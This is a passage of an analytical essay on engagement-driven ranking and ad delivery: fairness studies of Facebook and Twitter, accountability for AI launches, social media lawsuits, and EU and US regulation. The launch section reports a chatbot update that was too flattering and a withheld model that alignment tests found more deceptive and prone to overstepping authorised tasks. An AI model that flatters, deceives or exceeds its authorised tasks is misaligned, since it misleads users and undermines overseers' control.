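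Suppose an employer offers $1 per click for a job ad and asks Facebook to show it to both men and women. The table gives two invented cases.

| Case | User | Predicted chance of a click | The ad's score | Best competing ad | Does the user see the job ad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different predictions | Man | 1.2% | 1.2 cents | 1.1 cents | Yes |
| | Woman | 1.0% | 1.0 cents | 1.1 cents | No |
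| Different competition | Man | 1.0% | 1.0 cents | 0.9 cents | Yes |
| | Woman | 1.2% | 1.2 cents | 1.3 cents | No |

In the first case, a small difference in predicted clicks determines whether someone sees the ad. In the second, the woman is more likely to click, but she doesn't see the ad because other advertisers will pay more to reach her. Researchers have found evidence of both.

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to see who would receive them. They advertised eleven kinds of job with the same audience, budget and bidding strategy, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. In the most extreme cases, lumber job ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female, and taxi driver ads reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience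 that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was 51% Black. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers estimated it using public voter records.

Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because the ads ran at the same time and competed for the same people. Facebook also didn't seem to be waiting to see who clicked. When the researchers swapped the pictures in a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women who saw each ad reversed within an hour, even though men and women were clicking as often as before.

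To test whether software was analyzing the pictures, Ali and colleagues made some of them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but the image data remained in the file. Among US users as a whole, ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects still reached an audience that was 58% men, compared with 44% for stereotypically female subjects. Since users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook was apparently using the images to predict users' interest before they had responded to the ads.

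Ali and colleagues caution that they studied their own ads, so their results don't show how lumber companies' ads do in general. They call the differences "skew" and do not assume that all skew is wrong. An ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while an ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white, and they accept that the system might be working as intended in that case. They are more concerned about ads for jobs and housing, where US law prohibits discrimination.

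### When women's attention costs more

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) ran a Facebook ad in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They aimed it at all adults, but Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where Facebook showed it 45% more often to men than to women.

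Lambrecht and Tucker rejected the explanation that women were less interested, because women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%). They also rejected the idea that there were too few women on Facebook to show it to. If the algorithm had learned sexism from its surroundings, the gap should have been related to how countries treat women, but it wasn't related to women's education, their employment or general inequality between the sexes.

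The researchers concluded that fewer women than men saw the careers ad because advertisers pay more to reach women, especially younger women. The higher price is probably due to women making many household purchases. Data from an online retailer supported this, since women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to buy something. An algorithm that looks for the cheapest clicks will therefore show a careers ad to more men, even if everyone involved wants it to reach both sexes equally. The price difference can be small. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* puts it at a tiny fraction of a cent, with clicks from both sexes costing around 12 cents.

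Checking fairness by engagement alone can miss unequal exposure. The ad appeared to men about 2.53 million times and to women about 1.98 million times. Yet total clicks across all age groups were nearly equal, with 3,570 from men and 3,507 from women, because women clicked more often per showing.

This study is weaker evidence against engagement in particular than the one by Ali and colleagues, because the skew came from cost and would arise even if the platform predicted everyone's clicks perfectly. The two studies are compatible, and Ali and colleagues also found the price effect. Their ads' audiences were over 55% men with very low budgets and under 45% men with high budgets.

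Publishing the code would not have revealed the problem. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that a regulator reading it would have found an algorithm that keeps advertisers' costs down and does not mention women. They also tried to correct the imbalance with a separate campaign for women, but the platform rejected it because US law prohibits employment ads aimed at one sex.

### Correcting the audience

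In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over housing ads, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. In a settlement of other cases that year, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. Ali and colleagues argue that such limits don't address how the platform delivers ads and may make delivery matter more, because advertisers who can't choose a narrow audience leave more of the choice to the platform.

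Meta, formerly Facebook, agreed to change how it delivers ads when it settled a housing case with the US Department of Justice in June 2022. As a result, it introduced its variance reduction system in 2023. The system compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone eligible to see it. If the two groups differ by sex or estimated race, the system adjusts how the ad competes in later auctions. For example, if half of the eligible audience are women but only 35% of the showings so far have gone to women, the system makes the ad more likely to win auctions to reach women.

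This approach doesn't require anyone to know what caused the skew, so it should help whether women are missing out because of low predicted clicks or high prices. But it can't correct an audience that the advertiser has already made unrepresentative, and matching the audience may cost more per click.

Two European equality bodies, neither of them a court, have since reached similar conclusions about job ads. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook's ad algorithm had discriminated by sex, and France's Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination later that year.

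### Unequal reach for political accounts

People who post without paying also compete for attention, and both American parties have accused platforms of favouring the other. The evidence from Twitter mostly suggests an advantage for the right. In the largest study, conducted before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter's researchers and outside academics compared the algorithm with a chronological feed for about two million users. They found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

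Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, looked for the reason in the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected after the purchase. Most of the participants leaned left, so the researchers compared 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning or neutral accounts did, in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

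The algorithm also concentrated attention on fewer accounts. Participants' chronological feeds contained about 22,900 accounts, and their algorithmic feeds about 11,800. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but no such news organisation was in the top ten in the algorithmic feeds.

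The advantage for right-leaning accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and whether it was verified. Accounts verified under Twitter's old system, such as businesses and government officials, lost visibility. The researchers conclude that the algorithm may have rewarded agitation and closeness to Musk, and that right-leaning accounts happened to have more of both.

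That would clear Twitter of having a rule that favours conservatives, but the outcome would still be unfair. Civil users, whether conservative or progressive, lose out to angrier ones. Musk's attention is also a poor measure of merit, since he owned the platform and chose whom to reply to. The study is observational, so some other difference between the accounts could be responsible. Whatever the cause, readers may also be affected unequally. Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed departed further from the values of Democrats than from those of Republicans.

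### Prejudice in quick reactions

A ranking model learns from what people do, and people act with more prejudice when they act quickly. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Amanda Agan and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that algorithms trained on more automatic choices were more biased. They then examined two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. One ranks the News Feed, where people react to friends' posts with little thought. The other suggests new friends, whom people usually choose more deliberately. The News Feed showed people fewer posts from friends outside their own racial or religious group, but the researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

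The Facebook comparison alone can't confirm the explanation, because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how quickly people respond to them. The explanation is more convincing given the laboratory experiment, and it also fits the two-selves model.

Ranking can turn a slight bias into a large one. Suppose the predicted chance of a click is spread evenly between 5% and 15% for posts by friends from a user's own group, and between 4% and 14% for posts by other friends. If the feed has room only for posts above 13%, it will show 20% of the first set and 10% of the second. A difference of one percentage point in quick reactions therefore halves the share of posts the user sees from friends outside the group, which gives the user fewer chances to react to those friends.

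The argument about automatic behaviour works best for prejudices that people would reject if they noticed them. Bias against political opponents is not one of these, judging by the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences.

### Differences in what people want

Defenders of click prediction can reply that groups differ in their interests. If more men than women want to work in forestry, a lumberjack job ad that goes mainly to men may be well targeted, and showing it to equal numbers of men and women would waste the employer's money and many women's time.

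Whether this reply succeeds depends on what fairness requires. Suppose an audience is half men and half women, 100 of the men and 20 of the women would want a forestry job, and the employer can afford to show the ad 96 times.

| How the platform delivers the ad | Interested men who see it | Interested women who see it | Uninterested people who see it | Men's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
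| Same chance for everyone interested | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 | 0 | 83% |
| Relies partly on the user's sex | 90 of 100 | 6 of 20 | 0 | 94% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 48 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 28 women | 50% |

Only the last row meets demographic parity, which means equal rates of exposure across groups. A real difference in interest is a good reason to doubt that parity is the right standard for this ad, but the first two rows still don't meet it.

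Equality of opportunity requires that people who would want the job have the same chance of seeing it, whatever their sex. The first row meets that standard, so the difference in interest between men and women is a valid defense there. The second row does not, although its defenders could cite the same difference, because it reaches 90% of the interested men and 30% of the interested women. Both rows produce the same number of interested viewers, so a company that measured only engagement would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

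Some definitions of fairness concern the people who make the posts. Stray and colleagues describe a standard under which each item should get attention in proportion to its value to users. This standard allows some inequality because users are more interested in some items than others, but usually less inequality than a ranked list produces. A slightly less relevant item appears lower down and may get much less attention simply because of its position.

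The reply also needs evidence that the difference in interest exists. For the science careers ad, the evidence showed the opposite difference, since women clicked more. For the invisible pictures, Facebook acted on a prediction before it had any evidence about that ad. Past clicks are also doubtful evidence of interest if the platform decided what people could click on.

Fairness between users is also difficult because a company can equalise its service to two groups by making it worse for the better-served group. Stray and colleagues note that improving a product for one group often takes nothing from another, so it may be better to directly address what the poorly served group lacks. Other researchers have proposed accepting small losses for well-served users in exchange for large gains for others. A company that targets average engagement could justify this trade only if the average rose.

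People who aren't shown a job ad are unlikely to complain. A woman who wonders what jobs a men's magazine advertises can buy a copy, but she has no similar way to see the ads that Facebook shows to men. As Ali and colleagues point out, the platform may infer that she isn't interested in working at a lumber yard without her or the employer knowing.

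## Who answers for the metric

When the people a product harms can't see the harm, somebody else has to be able to find the problem and make the company fix it. Three questions help to test whether a company is accountable in this sense:

1. Can outsiders learn what the company optimises?
2. Can anyone stop a launch that the metric favours?
3. Do consequences follow when the product does harm?

The political scientist Mark Bovens similarly defines accountability as having to explain one's conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. His definition mostly concerns past conduct. The second question matters for software because a company can change a product for hundreds of millions of people in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, which is faster than any court can act.

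A favourable engagement metric makes an AI product harder to challenge. The company can tell critics that users liked the product, which is often true. An employee who wants to stop a launch has to argue from an impression against a measurement. Harm that nobody measures leaves no record, so people who later want compensation or new rules have to start from anecdotes.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had tracked how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month since 2023. But in early 2025, its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Altman and other leaders learned that something was wrong from puzzling emails users sent them in March. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including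 nine who went to hospital and three who died.

A company can have a good-faith reason not to search private conversations for distress, because searching intrudes on users' privacy. It also has a selfish reason, because its findings can become evidence against it. OpenAI now does search for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

### Stopping a launch

Before April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. In May 2025, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative evidence if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

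The promise gives uneasy testers a written rule to point to. But OpenAI decides when the rule applies, and outsiders can't see cases where staff raised a concern and the company launched anyway. In October 2025, five months after the promise, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A growth target and a blocking rule can coexist, but the target weakens the rule more than one might expect. Suppose a company produces 100 candidate updates, of which 20 are too flattering, and its tests catch 16 of those. Of the 84 candidates left, only 4, or about 5%, are too flattering. The company then picks ten of the 84 at random for A/B tests and launches the one that brings users back most often. If flattery always wins that contest, the company has about a 40% chance of launching a model that is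 too flattering, because choosing by return rate favors any flattering candidate the tests missed.

The clearest public sign that tests can stop a release came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Holding back a flagship model in a competitive market is costly, so this is evidence that OpenAI enforces its standards to some degree. But business customers would also hate deception and overstepping. A harder test of the May 2025 promise would be a model that fell short of the standards but that users clearly preferred.

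### Promises about engagement and advertising

OpenAI and Anthropic have made public commitments about engagement, and they differ most on advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it does not optimise for time spent. In February Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no advertisements. It argued that advertising would create an incentive to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return. It left open the possibility of changing this policy and promised to explain its reasons if it did.

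Anthropic's argument counts against OpenAI's use of return visits as a sign of usefulness. Anthropic has one less reason to chase engagement because it doesn't run advertisements, but it depends on subscription renewals, so it also gains when people come back.

Outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. Anyone who uses Claude can see whether it shows advertisements. It is harder to tell whether advertisements influence ChatGPT's answers, but with a lot of work, researchers could test this by sending the same questions from accounts that see advertisements and accounts that don't, then counting how often the replies recommend a sponsor. If the true rates were 22% and 20%, they would need about 6,500 replies from each set of accounts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

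Outsiders cannot check whether a company optimises for time spent, because they see only symptoms, such as replies that end with an offer to do more. A company could also literally keep a promise not to optimise for time, with no term for it in the reward signals, while training on user ratings that happen to favour replies which prolong the conversation. To check for either practice, an auditor would need the reward signals and their weights, the staff's targets, and the record of past launch decisions. The most informative entries would be launches where user metrics and behaviour tests gave conflicting results. X has published its ranking weights, which is more than either chatbot company discloses.

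### The social media trials

Courts can force companies to hand over such records. Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing their products to be addictive, and the first went to trial in 2026. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) and Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) describe most of the outcomes in this table.

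| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | In March, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million |
| New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | The jury imposed $375 million in March, and in August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the products |
| Four states against Meta, Oakland | The trial began on August 18, and eight days later Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $17.1 billion |
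| Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles | TikTok and YouTube settled before the trial, Meta by October 30 and Snap by November 2 |

Meta and Google asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the March verdict, and she refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). After Snap settled (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026), the March verdict remained the only one in the Los Angeles test cases.

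The $6 million verdict equals about 16 minutes of Meta's revenue, which exceeded $200 billion last year. It matters because of the other cases. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount, the total would be $18 billion, slightly more than the states obtained.

The first Los Angeles trial also revealed Meta's usage goals. Jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. According to press reports of his testimony in February 2026, a 2022 company document listed milestones for average daily use of Instagram that rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta used to set goals for time spent but had since changed its approach. In October 2023, 33 attorneys general filed a complaint against Meta, and California later released a largely unredacted copy, as ONME News reported. The complaint quotes an internal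 estimate that a 13-year-old user was worth roughly $270 to the company over a lifetime.

The public saw Zuckerberg's emails more than ten years after he wrote them, and only because a case went to trial. That delay shows how slowly outsiders learn what a company is aiming for, though a goal for time spent does not prove harm.

Settlements produce less of this kind of knowledge. Meta admitted no wrongdoing in Oakland, and Jackson (2026) points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the deal spared Zuckerberg from testifying there. The states won money and product changes but gave up a public finding on whether the products had caused the harm.

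### What Meta agreed to, and what a judge ordered

*Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta also agreed to hide like counts from them by default and offer them a feed that is not personalised. The terms still needed a court's approval when the California Attorney General announced them in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

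The daily limit means Meta gains much less from its most compulsive young users. If it pushed a teenager from 90 minutes a day to three hours, at most half an hour of the increase would now count towards its average. It still gains from pushing a light user from 20 minutes to 80. Infinite scroll stays, and teenagers get the personalised feed unless they opt out. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* criticises the deal for leaving important engagement-maximising features on by default.

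An independent auditor will be able to examine Meta's raw data, systems and internal documents to check whether it is following the agreement. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Regulators will therefore know much more about Meta than before, but parents and researchers may learn little.

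California's attorney general said Meta would pay over ten years, PBS reports. Even the full $17.1 billion would come to $1.7 billion a year, or about three days of Meta's revenue. Meta owes roughly $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments, in which case Meta will also tighten its own limits.

Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the psychological harm Meta's platforms cause children to pollution from factories. He ordered Meta to limit minors to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and to hide like counts, add warnings and restrict AI chatbots. But he left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations alone, reasoning that other companies use them too and that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage.

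That is a fair point about a single company, but if every company has adopted a feature because it raises engagement, no court can remove it from any one of them without being unfair to that company. The factory comparison suggests regulating all the companies together, since governments rarely regulate pollution one factory at a time. The order also applies only in New Mexico and sets Meta no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

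### The case against the verdicts

Many critics of these cases dislike Meta as much as the plaintiffs do. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, calls it a terrible company. But in *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026), he objects to judges deciding how apps should work, arguing that they have no expertise in product design or in the trade-offs that safety teams face. He concedes that Meta had suggested many of the changes in the judge's order.

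The main legal objection to the settlement is that a feed consists of speech. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, describes the settlement as jawboning, in which officials pressure a platform to restrict speech that the Constitution would not let them restrict directly. In this view, a state that may not order teenagers to stop reading after two hours should not get the same result by threatening a company with ruinous damages. Weiland (2026), in *No, the Meta Settlement Isn't a First Amendment Problem*, replies that technology companies have spent decades invoking free speech to get consumer protection laws struck down, and that such arguments weaken the constitutional right they rely on.

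Meta has also relied on Section 230, a US law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argued that the Los Angeles plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform. The argument has some merit, because nobody would scroll endlessly through dull posts. But in the two-selves model, how hard a feed is to put down also depends on which posts the company selects, for example when its ranking system picks the hundred most compulsive user posts out of ten thousand.

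A federal judge in California has considered whether that selection is the company's own speech. The state law SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge refused to block the law in August 2026, on the grounds that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* describes a repeated refusal in a case brought by Meta, Google and TikTok.

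Companies have reason to say that users chose what is in a feed when critics complain about it, but that the company chose it when a state regulates it. The audits of X suggest that the feed reflects users' preferences imperfectly at best, since it ran slightly counter to what users said they valued, and engineers at the company had set the weights by hand. This strengthens the companies' claim that ranking expresses their own judgement, but it also makes them more responsible for the results. Similarly, a newspaper that prints whatever sells has free speech but is still responsible for some of what it prints.

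Meta has sued to stop another California law, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16. Rijo (2026), in *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*, reports that fines of up to $50,000 per affected minor would start on January 1, 2027, and that Meta considers its own two-hour limit better protection.

Critics also doubt the science. The Cato Institute's *Cato’s Huddleston on What Meta’s Settlement Means for the Debate* warns against treating the settlement as proof that "social media addiction" exists or that the products are inherently harmful to teenagers. The warning is correct, since companies settle for many reasons. Neither of the two main psychiatric diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction as a disorder, although both list gambling disorder. In the experiments by Allcott and colleagues, cutting down on social media had no significant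 effect on adults' depression or anxiety.

Even so, a verdict for one person can be right when the average effect is close to zero. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence harmed one young woman, not whether Instagram harms teenagers in general. The psychologist Sonia Livingstone told Huamani and Schuettler that ample evidence shows more vulnerable children are more susceptible to these designs, but that it is unclear which features do the most damage. She expects the evidence for each feature to look weaker in isolation, because the combination is what matters. If she is right, laws that ban features one at a time may achieve less than their supporters hope.

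AEI, an American think tank, also objects that the settlement's age checks may reduce privacy for all users. It says the deal may amount to "regulatory capture via litigation", because it pays Meta's opponents more once Meta's rivals are bound. AEI calls the settlement a ten-year experiment because Meta's obligations expire after that.

### Regulation in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses all three tests. Its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a high usage figure brings more scrutiny. Those platforms must assess the risks of their services, including risks to minors and to mental wellbeing, every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also pay for an annual independent audit, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. For Meta, that would be over $12 billion,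 about what it guaranteed the American states over ten years.

The European Commission has used the rule on new features to stop one that was built to increase viewing, without first having to prove that it had harmed anyone. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that gave people points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks first. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

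In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law because of its infinite scroll, autplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Product teams usually count such numbers as successes. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which a company can answer before the Commission decides. TikTok called the findings categorically false.

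Since October 2025, the Act has also let approved researchers request a large platform's internal data to study these risks, though the platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. This could eventually let outsiders see long-run experiments that companies have kept private, but it depends on companies cooperating. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public. The Act also fits chatbots less well, because legislators wrote it mainly for services that carry other people's content.

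### Chatbots and American regulators

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

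An earlier draft of the law would also have required companies to take steps to stop their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging heavier use. Legislators removed that requirement, so the law addresses some results of optimising for engagement but still allows companies to do it. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This will be a new public record, but an increase will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users are in distress or that a company has become better at noticing them.

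In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm before and after launch. Such orders gather information and do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

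The companies' published promises can have legal consequences because the FTC can act against deceptive practices. A company that falsely claimed not to optimise for time spent could be deceiving its customers. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October make a similar argument about its description of ChatGPT as trustworthy.

A second New Mexico case suggests how expensive deception can be. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that a jury found over 43 million violations in Facebook's misleading statements about privacy, though it rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. The judge's award in October works out at under $600 per violation, but it is more than 26 times what Meta owes in the state's child-safety case. Meta expects to win on appeal. If awards like this survive, companies will have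 a strong reason to keep their promises about engagement, but also a reason to make fewer of them, since a company that says nothing about what it optimises can't be caught making a false statement about it.

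## Signals that could replace or correct engagement

A company that relies less on engagement, whether by choice or by court order, needs other signals for ranking items and training models. Companies already use most of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop used surveys about individual items, and that most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores.

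### Surveys about single items

A platform asks a random sample of users about one post, such as whether it was worth their time. It can't ask everyone about everything, so it trains a model on the answers to predict what each user would say about each post, and adds the prediction to the value function. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, using a "worth your time" prediction to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

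Surveys have the advantage that a platform can send them to a random sample of users, whereas a small share of users produces most clicks and likes. Platforms can also use surveys to learn why someone liked a post. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and the like doesn't show which.

The predictions are poor, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. They can still help with ranking. If both follow normal distributions, the top 1% of posts by predicted answer have real answers about half a standard deviation above average, which is around the 70th percentile. But the platform will misjudge many individual posts. The models also draw partly on engagement data, so a predicted "worth your time" answer may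 partly reflect how likely the user is to click.

Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

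A company can therefore choose a question based on the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Checking for such a correlation is a sensible way to validate a question, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can also use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial demotion.

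If creators start tailoring posts to the survey, I expect the posts to look worthwhile but not necessarily be true. A long, earnest and wrong explanation of a diet could do very well.

### Quality scores

A quality score describes an item and is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has used fact-checkers' labels and the amount of traffic a website gets from outside Facebook.

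Quality scores can measure honesty more directly than most signals based on users' reactions, because a rater can check whether something is accurate. They could flag many popular posts. In 2021 and 2022, Facebook released lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts, and between 60% and 80% of the posts failed a basic check, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied.

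When bad posts are rare, classifier errors are the main difficulty. If 200 of 10,000 posts are misleading, a classifier that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 180 misleading posts and 490 good ones. About 73% of the posts it demotes will therefore be good. If it makes more mistakes on posts in a particular dialect, it is also unfair to that dialect's speakers.

Scores based on a site's standing can also misjudge the quality of its reporting. Facebook, for example, has scored websites by how central they are in the network of links between sites. A new local paper may score badly on this measure even if its reporting is careful, and an established site can keep a high score for some time after its standards slip.

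### Negative feedback and user controls

Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, according to a 2022 internal analysis. Facebook still trained a model to predict dislike from light feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and added the prediction to its ranking. The "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%, the share of posts that users said led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

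People can abuse user reports by organising others to report an opponent. Some platforms cap the effect of reports or score users by how reliable their past reports have been. Facebook also looked for accounts that drew negative reactions from a diverse set of people, which is harder for one group to fake.

Controls are settings that users change themselves, such as muting a topic or choosing a chronological feed. On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use controls other than following accounts. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when hiding them was optional, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. If the two groups were alike, about a third of users kept whichever setting they were given. Meta's agreement to hide like counts from minors by default will therefore probably have far more effect than an optional switch would,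 although the benefit may be small. In an Instagram test, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing.

User satisfaction with controls is a doubtful measure. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls made users more satisfied, and other research in which users did not notice the large effects of real controls.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

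When a product uses a dozen or more signals, somebody has to decide how much each counts. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed learning these weights from data. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each item and estimate its probability from everything the user did. The designer picks one action whose meaning seems clear, called the anchor, to connect value to something observable. For Twitter notifications, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on a notification they value.

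It follows that, among notifications that got some other response, such as a retweet,

share not valued = share where the user pressed the button ÷ how often users press it when they don't value a notification

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and on 0.1% of all the notifications they retweet. Then they didn't value 5% of the notifications they retweeted (0.1% divided by 2%), so a retweet indicates value with 95% probability.

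Clicks need a correction, because people often click a notification to find out whether they want it, then press the button if they don't. Suppose they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they click. Dividing by 2% implies that they didn't want 70% of these and valued only 30%. But if people press the button on 4% of the clicked notifications they don't want, the right divisor is 4%, which implies that they didn't want 35% and valued 65%.

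The researchers found the same problem in data from millions of Twitter users. Their model first estimated a 32% probability that a user valued an item they clicked on, below the 50% the researchers had assumed before seeing any behaviour. When they accounted for users clicking on items before judging them, the estimate rose to 65%. The estimate for a reply was 93%.

The method needs further assumptions to estimate how often people press the button. The team compared notifications sent at random with ones an algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this step a rough heuristic.

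The figure for replies is hard to reconcile with the study of X by Epstein and colleagues, which found almost no relation between replies and people's values. Notifications differ from feeds, and the two studies measured different things, but the anchor may also explain some of the discrepancy. Someone enjoying a fight has little reason to press "See less often", so "value" here may mean little more than that a notification wasn't annoying enough to complain about. The researchers who studied notifications had considered using likes as the anchor, but noted that people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

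They checked whether the model's inferences made sense, not whether users were better off. If used as a target, the measure would also depend on the app's design. If Twitter made the button harder to find and kept using the old press rates, every notification would appear more valuable.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

In X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to posts and rate each other's notes. A simple majority decided which notes appeared until 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The company then switched to a "bridging" rule, which looks for approval from people who usually disagree. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula:

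predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

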